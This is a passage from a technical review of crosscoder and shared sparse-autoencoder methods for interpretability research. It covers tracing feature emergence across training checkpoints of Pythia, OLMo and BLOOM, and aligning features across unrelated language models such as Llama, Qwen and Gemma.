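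They also trained small models, with 31 million parameters, that differed only in the learning rate of the unembedding. A higher rate made the transition happen earlier, with little effect on the final loss. Each model was trained only once, but the result suggests that the timing of such transitions depends partly on the training setup.

Their work also complicates the attribution results. In Pythia-1B at step 1,000, the last layer's activation after "The keys to the cabinet" leads to the wrong verb, "is", with the model's own unembedding, but to "are" with the unembedding from the end of training. The model had already encoded that the subject was plural, but could not yet turn this into the right prediction. Ge and colleagues measure attribution through the scores that each checkpoint gives to the two verbs, so a feature with low attribution early in training may already be present in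 the activations before the unembedding can use it. Decoder norms don't depend on the unembedding in this way, so they are a more reliable measure of when a feature first appears.

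## At which checkpoint a feature matters for a task

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting what the model does on a particular task. In early checkpoints of Pythia-1B, this was true of a feature for the plural subject in "The keys to the cabinet". Decoder norms measure only whether a feature is present, so finding out when it starts to help with grammar requires a different measure.

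In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Deniz Bayazit, Antoine Bosselut and Aaron Mueller propose the relative indirect effect (RelIE), the share of a feature's estimated effect on a task that falls on each checkpoint. They apply it to subject-verb agreement in three open models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B.

### Choosing checkpoints

Bayazit and colleagues compare only two or three checkpoints at a time, so the choice of checkpoints matters a lot. Throughout training, they track the model's accuracy on the agreement task and the cosine similarity between different checkpoints' middle-layer activations on the same sentences. They pick checkpoints where either measure changes sharply, and add the last one to see what remains at the end of training.

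| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens | Accuracy on agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 128M, 1B, 4B, 286B | From near chance (50%) at 128M to above 90% at 4B, then stable |
| OLMo-1B | 2B, 4B, 33B, 3T | First jump at 2B, mostly flat after 33B |
| BLOOM-1B | 550M, 6B, 55B, 341B | Jump at 6B, larger in some languages than others, flat after 55B |

Pythia was trained on 286B tokens over 143,000 steps, or two million tokens per step, so its checkpoints at 1B and 4B tokens lie near steps 500 and 2,000. Ge and colleagues found a turning point between them, near step 1,000. Subject-verb agreement with irregular plurals seems to improve before that point, and agreement in harder sentences, where a distracting clause separates the subject from the verb, seems to improve after it.

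Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on this choice of checkpoints. In Pythia, the stretch from 4B to 286B tokens is more than 98% of training, and a feature that matters only at 286B could have become useful at any point in that stretch. The similarity signal drops even when features merely rotate, so a drop can suggest where to look but cannot show that the model has learned a new concept.

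### How well the crosscoders rebuild each checkpoint

Each crosscoder has 16,384 features and is trained on 400 million tokens, with an L1 penalty on decoder norms. The text comes from the model's own pretraining data, except for BLOOM, where substitute text matches the proportions of the ten most common languages in that data. The activations come from layer 8 of 16 in Pythia and OLMo, and layer 12 of 24 in BLOOM. Most of the findings come from triplets of checkpoints, and pairs serve as a check on them.

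Bayazit and colleagues say in their summary that putting the reconstructions into the models raises cross-entropy loss by less than 0.2 in most cases and by about 0.35 for distant checkpoints. In their full results, 20 of 27 values are 0.20 or below, but the largest are well above 0.35. In the triplets, the loss rises by 0.43 for OLMo's last checkpoint and 0.54 for Pythia's. If these figures are in nats, a rise of 0.54 means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token falls to about 58% of its former value.

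Bayazit and colleagues point out that the low figures for early checkpoints are partly an artefact, because a model that predicts badly has less performance to lose. The high figures for the final checkpoints matter more, since the crosscoder misses the most there and the claims about features that arise late in training depend on those checkpoints.

### From an indirect effect to RelIE

Each test example is the beginning of a sentence with one right and one wrong next token. After "The octopi", for instance, "have" is right and "has" is wrong. The metric is

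$$m(x)=\log p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\log p(\text{right}\mid x)$$

so a lower value is better. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is the change in $m$ when its strength goes to zero. Suppose a checkpoint gives "have" a probability of 0.4 and "has" 0.1, and without the feature these become 0.3 and 0.15. Then $m$ rises from −1.39 to −0.69 and the indirect effect is about 0.69. A positive effect means the feature helps.

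Removing 16,384 features one at a time would be slow, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate the effects with integrated gradients, the same averaging of derivatives that Ge and colleagues use. For feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{\,c}=-f_i\cdot\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\frac{\partial m^c}{\partial f_i}\Big|_{k/10}$$

where the ten points run from a strength of zero up to nine tenths of the original. Ten gradient passes give estimates for all features at once. After averaging over the examples, RelIE divides the size of the effect at one checkpoint by the total over all of them:

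$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i^{\,c}=\frac{|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{\,c}|}{\sum_{c'}|\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}{}_i^{\,c'}|}$$

If a feature has effects of 0.06, −0.03 and 0.21 at three checkpoints, their absolute values add up to 0.30, so its RelIE values are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

RelIE ignores the sign of an effect. At the second checkpoint the feature makes the wrong verb more likely, but its RelIE there would be 0.1 whether it helped or hurt. A feature with effects of −0.2 and 0.2 at two checkpoints would score 0.5 at both and look like a stable shared feature, although it went from harming performance to improving it. The signed effects would show this change, but Bayazit and colleagues plot them only for the features with the highest and lowest values. Averaging over examples can also hide the sign before RelIE is computed. A feature that helps on half the sentences and hurts equally on the rest has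 an average effect of zero and never enters the ranking.

The example also leaves out a cut-off. Bayazit and colleagues set average effects below 0.1 to zero (presumably in absolute value, since their plots include the lowest effects). If they did this before the division, the first two effects in the example would become zero and the result would be 0, 0 and 1, as if the feature mattered only at the last checkpoint. Many of the published results are 0, 0 and 1 to two decimals, and some of those zeros may be small effects. But other results include shares of 0.01, which could pass the cut-off only if the feature's total effect was nearly 7 or more, so perhaps the cut-off served mainly to select features.

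RelIE also discards the size of the effects, so values of 0.6, −0.3 and 2.1 would give the same shares as the example. Effects in general probably tend to grow over training, because a well-trained model usually separates right from wrong answers by a wider margin. That growth would shift many features' shares towards the later checkpoints.

### How presence and effect come apart

The derivative in the estimate is the dot product of the feature's decoder vector $d_i^c$ with $g^c$, the gradient of the metric with respect to the checkpoint's activation. The gradient measures how the layers above respond to each direction. In this hypothetical case the decoder vector is the same at both checkpoints:

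| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decoder vector | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Gradient of the metric | (0.04, −0.03) | (−0.06, −0.03) |
| Dot product | 0 | −0.30 |
| Estimated effect at strength 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Relative decoder norm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RelIE | 0 | 1 |

The feature is equally present at both, but at the early checkpoint the later layers do not use its direction for this task.

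The RelIE formula includes the decoder vector, so the L1 penalty can distort the result. If the penalty shrinks a weak decoder vector to zero at a checkpoint, the estimated effect there is also zero, even if the model uses the feature at that checkpoint.

All the checkpoints also share the same strength $f_i$. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a crosscoder's joint encoding does not show which model made a feature active. They compare a small reasoning model before and after distillation, in which a teacher model scores every token the student writes. The student's shares of the decoder norms barely differ before and after, but with one of the teachers, a feature active on the word "Wait" becomes active 35% less often. RelIE could easily miss this kind of change, because it multiplies both checkpoints' derivatives by the same strength.

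Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by feeding one student checkpoint's activation into both student inputs of the crosscoder, while keeping the teacher's input fixed. This works because the student's activations before and after training differ by only 7–12% of their length. Pythia's activations change far more between 1B and 286B tokens, so the same method would probably give the encoder inputs unlike any it was trained on.

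### Checking the estimates against ablation

For Pythia and OLMo, Bayazit and colleagues test whether RelIE predicts the effect of removing a feature. For each of four kinds of agreement sentence, they take the ten features with the largest estimated effects, remove them one by one at two checkpoints, and divide the change in the metric at the later checkpoint by the change at the earlier one. They then rank the features by this ratio and use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, to compare this ranking with the rankings by RelIE and by relative decoder norm.

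| Checkpoints | RelIE | Relative decoder norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, 128M and 1B | 0.957 | 0.710 |
| Pythia, 1B and 4B | 0.937 | 0.870 |
| Pythia, 4B and 286B | 0.942 | 0.781 |
| OLMo, 2B and 4B | 0.971 | 0.925 |
| OLMo, 4B and 33B | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| OLMo, 33B and 3T | 0.932 | 0.797 |

Averaged over the three rows for each model, the correlation for RelIE is 0.945 in Pythia and 0.939 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.888 for the decoder norm. RelIE has the higher correlation in 20 of the 24 comparisons. The widest gap, 0.934 against 0.316, is in Pythia between 128M and 1B tokens, on sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer". Each correlation is noisy because it uses only ten features, but the pattern is fairly consistent. The decoder norm is nearly as good as RelIE, or slightly better, for some neighbouring checkpoints, but it is clearly worse when one checkpoint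 is barely trained or the two are far apart in training.

RelIE has an advantage in this test because it estimates the same quantity that ablation measures, on the same task. The result is still useful, since Bayazit and colleagues warn that gradient methods do not guarantee a causal relationship, and the ablations largely resolve that concern for the features they removed. They don't resolve it for features that the gradients wrongly rank low, which were never ablated. Removing features one at a time can also miss two features that do the same job, since the model can still use one when the other is gone.

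Steering would be a further check. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) uses a similar estimate to find crosscoder features that affect whether a reasoning model writes "wait", then steers the model with those features to see how its reasoning changes.

### From word endings to grammar

The four kinds of sentence come from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, and supply 3,577 examples. Bayazit and colleagues selected the ten features with the largest effects at each Pythia checkpoint and described them from the texts that activate them most. They did this labelling themselves, without seeing the RelIE values. The triplet of 1B, 4B and 286B tokens gives 24 features:

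| Where the effect falls | Number | What the features respond to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1B and 4B | 4 | The endings "-ans" and "-ists", art-related professions, singular nouns after "This" |
| 1B and 286B | 3 | "man", "woman", newlines |
| 4B | 7 | Plural nouns (three features), compound nouns, full stops; two without a description |
| 4B and 286B | 1 | No description |
| 286B | 9 | Names (three), newlines (two), plural nouns in technical writing, nouns formed from verbs, prepositions; one without a description |

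The clearest change is between 1B and 4B tokens. At 1B, the model relies on features for particular words and endings. A model that recognises "man" and "-ists" can get many verbs right without representing plurals in general. By 4B, it has features for whole classes of noun, such as plural nouns for people ("students", "bloggers"). This fits the order in which Ge and colleagues saw features form.

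Bayazit and colleagues conclude that features for more abstract grammar continue to emerge after accuracy levels off at 4B. Their best examples are a feature for prepositions (RelIE 0.00, 0.01, 0.99) and one for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" (0.00, 0.18, 0.82). A separate crosscoder trained only on the checkpoints at 4B and 286B also has a late feature for prepositions, so that example does not depend on a single crosscoder. But five of the nine features specific to 286B respond to names or newlines. There is good evidence that features turn over after 4B, but not that they generally shift towards grammar.

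The OLMo results weaken the case for a shift toward more abstract features during training. Among the checkpoints at 4B, 33B and 3T tokens, the feature for nouns formed from verbs matters only at 4B, although the similar feature in Pythia is among the late ones. Of the seven features specific to 3T, three respond to newlines, one to punctuation or conjunctions after names, and one to plural nouns for countable objects. The other two have no description. The paper's example of continuing abstraction, a feature for plural nouns that describe people's jobs or attributes, scores 0.00, 0.50 and 0.50 at the three checkpoints, so it matters as much at 33B as at 3T. Bayazit and colleagues note that OLMo may retain surface-level features more than Pythia does.

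OLMo also has two features that are both described as detecting regular plural nouns. One has its whole effect at the 4B checkpoint and the other at the 33B checkpoint. It seems more likely that the crosscoder split one feature into successive entries, as happened with the induction features in Pythia-160M, than that the model stopped detecting plural nouns and then learned to do so again. Some of the other features that appear new are probably also successors to earlier ones, with the same function carried out slightly differently.

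The labels are also subjective, as Bayazit and colleagues admit. They describe feature 3852 in Pythia once as detecting the singular noun "man" and once as detecting the letters "man", which also occur in "manned aircraft". The choice of description determines whether the feature counts as grammatical or as a token detector. The conclusion about growing abstraction depends on a few dozen such decisions.

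### Features for several languages in BLOOM

BLOOM can be used to test whether one model comes to use the same features for different languages. The English and French test sentences come from CLAMS, another agreement benchmark. At 6B tokens, BLOOM uses some features that are active only in English, such as one for the main verb of a sentence (0.78, 0.14 and 0.07 at 6B, 55B and 341B tokens). One feature responds to words for "boss" in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi, and matters at all three checkpoints, though a little less at the last. Another, for relative pronouns such as "que", "that" and "who", has almost equal effects at all three.

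Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging into cross-lingual ones. But a crosscoder does not trace one feature into another, so the evidence for merging is that some features lose their effect while others gain it. The most direct example is the comparison of the 550M-token and 6B-token checkpoints, where a feature for the French word "et" belongs almost entirely to the earlier checkpoint and a feature for "who" and "that" in five languages belongs entirely to the later one. One exception is a feature for plural nouns, active in six languages, that has most of its effect at 6B and almost none at 341B (0.83, 0.14, 0.03).

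The narrow benchmark also affects which features appear. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that the "boss" feature ranks high because that noun is common in the test sentences. The feature is evidence of a concept that several languages share, but its high rank is not evidence that it is important to BLOOM in general.

A broader measure of sharing uses MultiBLiMP, a multilingual benchmark, and counts how many of the ten most important features two languages have in common. For English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap is moderate at 6B, slightly lower at 55B, and much higher at 341B. Accuracy is about the same at 55B and 341B, even though sharing rises. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) supports the general trend without using a crosscoder. It finds that individual neurons come to encode the same concepts across languages as pretraining proceeds.

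It is less clear what the languages share at 341B. The annotated lists for English and French share seven features specific to that checkpoint. Two respond to punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no description. Bayazit and colleagues attribute the overlap partly to similar agreement rules, but these seven features provide no evidence of that. In a different analysis, *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that some of the most consistently shared features are active on the punctuation at the end of a sentence.

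Hindi and Arabic share fewer features with the other languages. Most of Hindi's important features are active only in Hindi and mark things like tense, aspect and possession. Bayazit and colleagues report that most of Hindi's overlap with other languages comes from punctuation and brackets. They suggest that Hindi and Arabic share less because they have more complex agreement (a Hindi verb may agree with its subject or its object, depending on aspect), use different scripts, and make up less of the training data.

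The amount of data does not fully explain the difference. Portuguese makes up 6% of the ten-language mix and Arabic 5%, yet Portuguese shares many more features, presumably because of its script and its closeness to Spanish and French. But a different script and grammar do not entirely prevent sharing. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), a GPT-2 model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese developed features in its middle layers that respond to several languages. That measure pools all four languages, so Arabic might still share less than the rest.

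The crosscoder's own training text could add to the gap. Hindi is 2% of it, or about 8 million tokens, compared with 60 million for French and 140 million for English, so the dictionary may describe BLOOM's processing of Hindi less well than its processing of French. Training a crosscoder on equal amounts of each language would help show how much of the gap comes from BLOOM and how much from the dictionary.

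## Matching inputs and features between models with different tokenizers and sizes

Models from unrelated families are harder to compare than checkpoints of one training run. Before training a crosscoder on them, researchers have to pair activations that have comparable sizes and come from the same stretch of text and comparable depths.

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained what they describe as the first crosscoders across architectures. One compares Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The other compares OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder had 131,072 features and trained on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs.

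### Matching text across tokenizers

The year "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in another. Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm goes through both token lists together and compares the text that the tokens spell out:

1. Compare the next token of each model. If the two spell the same text, keep both activations and move on.
2. If not, open a window at that point in each list, and add the next token to the window with the shorter text.
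3. Repeat this until both windows spell the same text. Keep only the activation at the last token of each window, and continue after it.
4. If neither window can grow any further, stop and return the pairs found so far.

For "1989", the algorithm first compares "1989" with "198". They differ, so the second window grows to "198" + "9", which matches. The algorithm then pairs the first model's activation at "1989" with the second model's activation at "9". Sometimes both windows have to grow. If one tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un" + "happiness" and another into "unh" + "app" + "iness", the windows match only at the end of the word, so the algorithm pairs the activations at "happiness" and "iness".

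The algorithm keeps the last token because these models read from left to right, so by the end of the window both have read the same text. At "198", the second model hasn't reached the 9, so its activation would be the same if the year were 1980 or 1984. Jiralerspong and Bricken only hope that the last activation captures the meaning of the whole window. They discard the others, so a feature that the second model uses only on unfinished numbers cannot enter the dictionary. The algorithm also skips special tokens, such as those that mark the turns in a chat, so the crosscoder learns nothing about what the models compute there.

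In a test on 1,000 texts, the matching algorithm failed on 8 (0.8%) for Llama and Qwen and on 9 (0.9%) for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek. The share of lost tokens is probably smaller, because the algorithm keeps every pair it found before failing. The failures were not random. For each pair of models, seven of the failed texts were chats, and common causes were curly quotation marks, emoji and other special characters. Some failed texts were in Korean or Chinese. A comparison that depends on such text would have somewhat less data than the overall rate suggests.

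*SharedSAE* extends the algorithm to four models at once and reports per-token figures. Of four million matched windows in English web text, 93% contain a single token from each model, so the tokenizers mostly agree on English. Discarding unmatched remainders removes only 0.05% of tokens, and merging several tokens into one window removes another 5–7%, depending on the model. All nine partial failures involved either a 17-digit reference number or a script such as Khmer, Lao or Hebrew, whose characters some tokenizers split. How well matching works on a corpus mostly in such scripts is an open question.

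### Scale, depth and width

If one model's activations are ten times as long as the other's, its squared errors are about a hundred times as large, and the crosscoder's training will mostly serve that model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore rescale each model's activations so that their median length is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the models' widths. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 numbers in each activation and the DeepSeek model has 4,096, so both get a median length of about 59. Using a common length matters here. If one instead scaled every single number to a typical size of 1, the wider model would have longer activations, and its squared errors would count about 1.4 times as much.

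Scaling activations to a common median length still leaves outliers. Some of Qwen's activations, especially at the first token of a text, are up to ten times as long as the median, and one of them can add as much to the squared error as a hundred ordinary activations. During training, Jiralerspong and Bricken exclude from the loss any activation more than twice the median length in its batch. The crosscoder therefore gets no training signal from these positions, even if the model does something important there.

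Researchers must also choose which layers to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken use the middle layers, which for the second pair means layer 12 of GPT-OSS and layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. This is a convention, because two models may not have done the same amount of processing by their middle layers. The choice affects the result. *SharedSAE* reads its four models at about 85% of their depth. In an earlier, smaller run that also tried half depth, the features of one model explained on average 65% of the variance in the others' activations at half depth, compared with 60% at 85% depth. Later layers presumably have more to do with choosing the next token, which depends on the tokenizer.

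Unequal widths are the easiest of these differences to handle, since a crosscoder already has separate encoder and decoder matrices for each model. For widths of 4,096 and 2,880 and 131,072 features, these matrices contain about 1.8 billion weights in total. Lindsey and colleagues could check whether a feature's decoder vectors point the same way in a base model and its chat version. That comparison is meaningless for unrelated models, even if their widths are equal, because the 50th number in one model's activation has no connection to the 50th number in the other's.

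### Carrying a steering vector from Llama to Qwen

The decoder vectors are in separate spaces, so checking that feature 500 is the same thing in both models requires another method. Jiralerspong and Bricken test this by translating steering vectors. They start with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to a character trait. They compute these in Llama for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, using a method that does not involve a crosscoder.

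To translate a vector $v^A$ from Llama, they select the ten features whose Llama decoder vectors $d_i^A$ have the highest cosine with it. They use only features that the crosscoder treats as shared. The translated vector is the weighted average of the same features' decoder vectors in Qwen:

$$v^B=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i^B}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\cos(d_i^A,v^A)$$

If there were only two features, with cosines of 0.3 and 0.1, the result would be three quarters of the first Qwen vector plus one quarter of the second. Finally, they rescale $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$ and steer Qwen with it.

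For sycophancy, they report that the steered Qwen behaved strikingly like the steered Llama, and they take this as strong evidence that the two sets of decoder vectors correspond. They also checked whether the dictionary already contained the persona vectors. The highest cosine similarity between a persona vector and any feature was 0.38 for sycophancy, 0.35 for evil and 0.26 for hallucination. These values are far below 1 but well above the roughly 0.07 expected from the best of 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions. So the dictionary has several features related to sycophancy but none for sycophancy itself.

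I would expect this kind of result even if a few of the ten features did not correspond, because an average can hide a few mismatches. The result therefore supports the alignment as a whole more than the match for any single feature. It would also help to know how well an ordinary linear map from Llama's activations to Qwen's transfers the same vectors. If that map does equally well, the success reflects a similarity between the two models that can be found without a crosscoder.

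### Dictionaries for more than two models

Comparing ten models in pairs would take 45 crosscoders, each with its own features to label. A single crosscoder could cover all ten, but its encoder computes each feature's strength from the activations of every model, so using it to study one model would require running the other nine as well.

Two methods from outside language modelling address parts of this problem. Thasarathan and colleagues introduced Universal SAEs in 2025 for vision models. At each training step, the encoder of one randomly chosen model turns the batch into features, and every model's decoder reconstructs that model's own activations from them. Each encoder therefore learns to work without the others. SPARC, by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, compares vision models and models that combine images with text. It scales every activation to length 1, which discards the information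 in the activation's size. It then sums each feature's strength across the models and makes the features with the highest sums active for all of them.

*SharedSAE* combines and adapts these ideas for language models, and tests the resulting method on four base models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Each activation has 2,048 numbers in the first three models and 1,152 in Gemma. The dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at a time, and is trained on 3.9 million matched positions.

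Each model $s$ has its own encoder, which gives a list of strengths $f^s$ for all the features. The paper calls these lists votes. Before adding them up, the method divides each list by its length:

$$I=\mathrm{TopK}_{128}\Big(\sum_s \frac{f^s}{\|f^s\|}\Big)$$

The result $I$ is a single set of 128 features used for all the models. The division affects only which features are chosen. Each model then rebuilds its activation from those features with its own original strengths.

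A small example shows why the division matters. Suppose there are two models and three features, and only one feature may be active.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A's strengths | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Model B's strengths | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Sum of raw strengths | 400 | 300.6 | 0.8 |
| A divided by its length (500) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B divided by its length (1) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
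| Sum after division | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With raw strengths, A's values alone determine the choice, so feature 1 is selected even though B doesn't use it. After the division, feature 2 is selected because both models use it. A's activation is still rebuilt with a strength of 300, and B's with 0.6.

This problem arises in practice because the typical activation lengths of the four models differ by a factor of about a thousand. With raw strengths, Gemma accounted for 93% of the vote. Scaling the input activations to a common size, much as Jiralerspong and Bricken do, reduced Gemma's share to 7% but raised Llama's to 40%. Only rescaling the votes themselves gave each model a quarter. This improved reconstruction only slightly, from 91.9% to 93.0% of what separate SAEs achieve, so the main benefit is that no model dominates the choice of features.

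Two further parts of the training link the models. The first, cross-reconstruction, requires each model's decoder to rebuild that model's activation from every other model's strengths, after rescaling them, as well as from its own. In the example, A's list is 500 times as long as B's, so A's strength of 300 on feature 2 becomes 0.6, and B's decoder uses this number in place of B's own. In an early version of the experiment, leaving out cross-reconstruction hardly changed how well models rebuilt their own activations, but it reduced the variance that one model's features explained in another model from 60% to 4%.

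The other part is training each model to select features alone. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features for all four. In the same early version, Gemma's score when selecting alone was 0.727 with this training and 0.155 without it.

### How well the shared dictionary rebuilds each model

The main comparison is with dedicated SAEs, one for each model, with the same number of features and active features. The table gives the variance explained on held-out text. For SharedSAE and SPARC, each model selects its features independently. The last column is calculated from the others.

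| | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean | Mean without Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.831 | 0.819 |
| SharedSAE | 0.804 | 0.794 | 0.795 | 0.821 | 0.803 | 0.798 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.743 | 0.750 | 0.787 | 0.760 | 0.751 |
| SPARC | 0.747 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.251 | 0.613 | 0.734 |
| Crosscoder | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.233 | 0.574 | 0.687 |

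SharedSAE reaches 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' mean, a small loss for using one set of features instead of four. Its lead over the crosscoder is 0.23, but it falls to 0.11 without Gemma.

It is hard to tell what went wrong with Gemma because *SharedSAE* says little about how the researchers ran the crosscoder. They wrote their own implementation and say they checked it against published numbers, but the appendix they cite for details describes only the other baselines. They don't say how they scaled the crosscoder's inputs. Gemma has by far the largest activations, so a crosscoder trained on raw activations should have rebuilt Gemma best. I suspect they scaled the inputs in a way that gave Gemma too little influence, as happened when they scaled the inputs of their own method. They also don't say whether all four models or only one supplied the strengths in this test. If only one did, the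 crosscoder was tested under conditions that didn't occur in its training.

Part of the remaining gap arises because the crosscoder gives each feature a single strength shared by all four models. It therefore has 128 numbers to describe four activations, while SharedSAE has 128 for each model. SharedSAE's better reconstruction is expected given this difference and doesn't show that the crosscoder's features are worse. The score of 0.57 also isn't typical of crosscoders across families. Jiralerspong and Bricken report 0.817 for a standard crosscoder on Llama and Qwen, although with two models instead of four and four times as many features, 200 of them active.

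Another comparison puts the reconstructions back into the models and measures how well the models still predict text. The score is 1 if predictions are as good as before and 0 if they are no better than with a constant average activation. The dedicated SAEs score 0.963, SharedSAE 0.957, the Universal SAE 0.925 and the crosscoder 0.882. Without Gemma, the crosscoder scores higher than the Universal SAE (0.933 against 0.917), even though it explains less variance. The loss from sharing is more visible in the full distribution of predictions, where SharedSAE diverges from the original model about a fifth more than the dedicated SAEs do.

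### Joint and solo selection

With joint selection, all the models' activations together determine a single set of active features, which every model uses, whereas with solo selection, each model's 128 active features depend only on its own activation. Because joint selection forces the models to share active features, it accounts for part of any agreement in how a feature behaves across them.

The correlation of a feature's strengths in two models shows how large this effect can be. Suppose joint selection makes a feature active on 1% of tokens, necessarily the same tokens in both models. Let the strengths on those tokens average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and let them be completely unrelated between the models. If the calculation includes the other 99% of tokens, where both strengths are zero, the correlation is

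$$\frac{1-0.01}{(1-0.01)+0.5^2}\approx 0.80$$

So a correlation of 0.8 can come entirely from the shared pattern of being on and off. *SharedSAE* does include the zeros, for the good reason that under solo selection a feature that is active in only one model is a real disagreement. These are the median correlations over features:

| | Joint selection | Solo selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPARC | 0.94 | 0.00 |
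| SharedSAE | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.43 |

SPARC looks slightly better than SharedSAE under joint selection and far worse under solo selection, where its median correlation is zero. That median exaggerates the problem. For a given token, SPARC's four models still agree on 49 of their 128 features, not far below SharedSAE's 59. But Gemma selects only about 7,700 different features, while OLMo selects about 31,000. For pairs that include Gemma, the calculation covers only the frequent features, whose median correlation is about 0.75. For the other pairs, it covers tens of thousands of rarely active features that do not correspond at all, and these pull the overall median down to zero.

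For SharedSAE, 59 of 128 features coincide, compared with about three expected by chance. These 59 carry most of the information, since rebuilding the activations from them alone explains 0.725 of the variance, compared with 0.803 for all 128. Their median correlation of 0.79 is close to the 0.77 found when matching two dedicated SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different seeds.

However, solo selection does not remove the influence of training. In half of the steps, one model's choice of features is used for all four models, which rewards the encoders for choosing the same features, and cross-reconstruction rewards them for activating those features at similar strengths. The researchers acknowledge that training directly optimises two of their three tests of sharing. The third is whether a feature has the same meaning in every model. They had 90 features each labelled four times,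 each time from a different model's top examples and without reference to the other labels. For 88 of the features, the four labels described the same concept. But the researchers had picked most of the candidates partly for their high correlation between models, so this rate does not apply to the dictionary as a whole.

They also steered each model with 12 labelled features, using the model's own decoder vector. Setting a feature to the strength it reaches on its strongest examples raised the share of generated texts containing the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Random features of the same size changed the rate by at most 4 points. This is a more systematic check than the translated persona vectors, since it tests individual features and has a control. Features for broad topics, such as geology, steered all four models, while those that detect a particular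 kind of word, such as the names of months, steered none. The researchers also listed the 30 tokens that a feature makes more likely in each model. The median overlap between two models was 19%, compared with none for random pairs of features, so features that respond to the same text evidently do not have the same effect on the output.

### Attaching a new model to a finished dictionary

SharedSAE adds each new model to an existing dictionary, which keeps the labels that would be lost by training a new one. It freezes the existing encoders and decoders and trains only an encoder, a decoder and offsets for the new model. In half of the steps, the original models jointly select the features from which the new model must rebuild its activation, and in the other half the new model selects them alone. Training took between 45 and 67 minutes on one GPU.

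*SharedSAE* tested the procedure by training the dictionary on three of its four models and attaching the fourth, repeating this for each model. When they selected features alone, the attached models explained between 0.769 and 0.812 of the variance. The paper reports this as 97–98% of what a dedicated SAE achieves. That comparison seems to use dedicated SAEs with shorter training, which is fair because the attached models also had the shorter training. Compared with the fully trained dedicated SAEs in the table above, the figure is about 94–96%.

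They then attached three models from outside the original four:

- Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is the post-trained version of a model that was already in the dictionary. It reached 100.6% of its own dedicated SAE.
- Hunyuan-1.8B comes from Tencent, a company with no model in the original set, and reached 101.0%.
- Qwen3.5-2B has a partly different architecture, in which three of every four blocks use a cheaper form of attention. It reached 97%, but only 43% if it never selected features alone during training.

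These scores show that the new models can use the dictionary, but not that its labels still apply. A new model's encoder and decoder can change, and the procedure as described doesn't stop it from using a feature for something else in the steps where it selects features alone. To check this, the researchers compared feature strengths between the new and original models. The median correlations were between 0.78 and 0.79 for Qwen3.5 and Llama-Instruct, the same as among the original four models, so the labels probably carry over for most features.

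A frozen dictionary contains only features that were useful for the original models, so it has no feature for something that only the new model has learned. The reconstruction will either omit it or express it through features with other labels. A score of 97% or even 101% does not rule this out, because a rare feature contributes very little to the variance. The method is therefore better suited to finding familiar features in a new model than to discovering new ones.

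### A dense space with one adapter per model

One can also align the models first and look for features afterwards. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) connects each model to a common space of 3,072 dimensions. Unlike a sparse dictionary, this space is dense, so all of its coordinates are normally nonzero at once. Each model has one linear map into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small networks that organise the space. Going from Llama to Qwen uses Llama's map in and Qwen's map out, so no pair of models needs its own map.

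The maps between each model's activations and a common space are trained on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, all read at half depth. The activations must come from points in the text where all the tokenizers have a token boundary, which has much the same effect as matching windows. Before mapping, each model's activations are adjusted so that they vary by similar amounts in all directions. The loss has three parts. The first two train the maps to recover each model's activation from its own representation in the common space and from the other models' activations. The third trains them to place activations for the same text closer together than those for different texts. Adding a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, required training only its two maps, with everything else frozen, and about 10,000 matched positions were enough.

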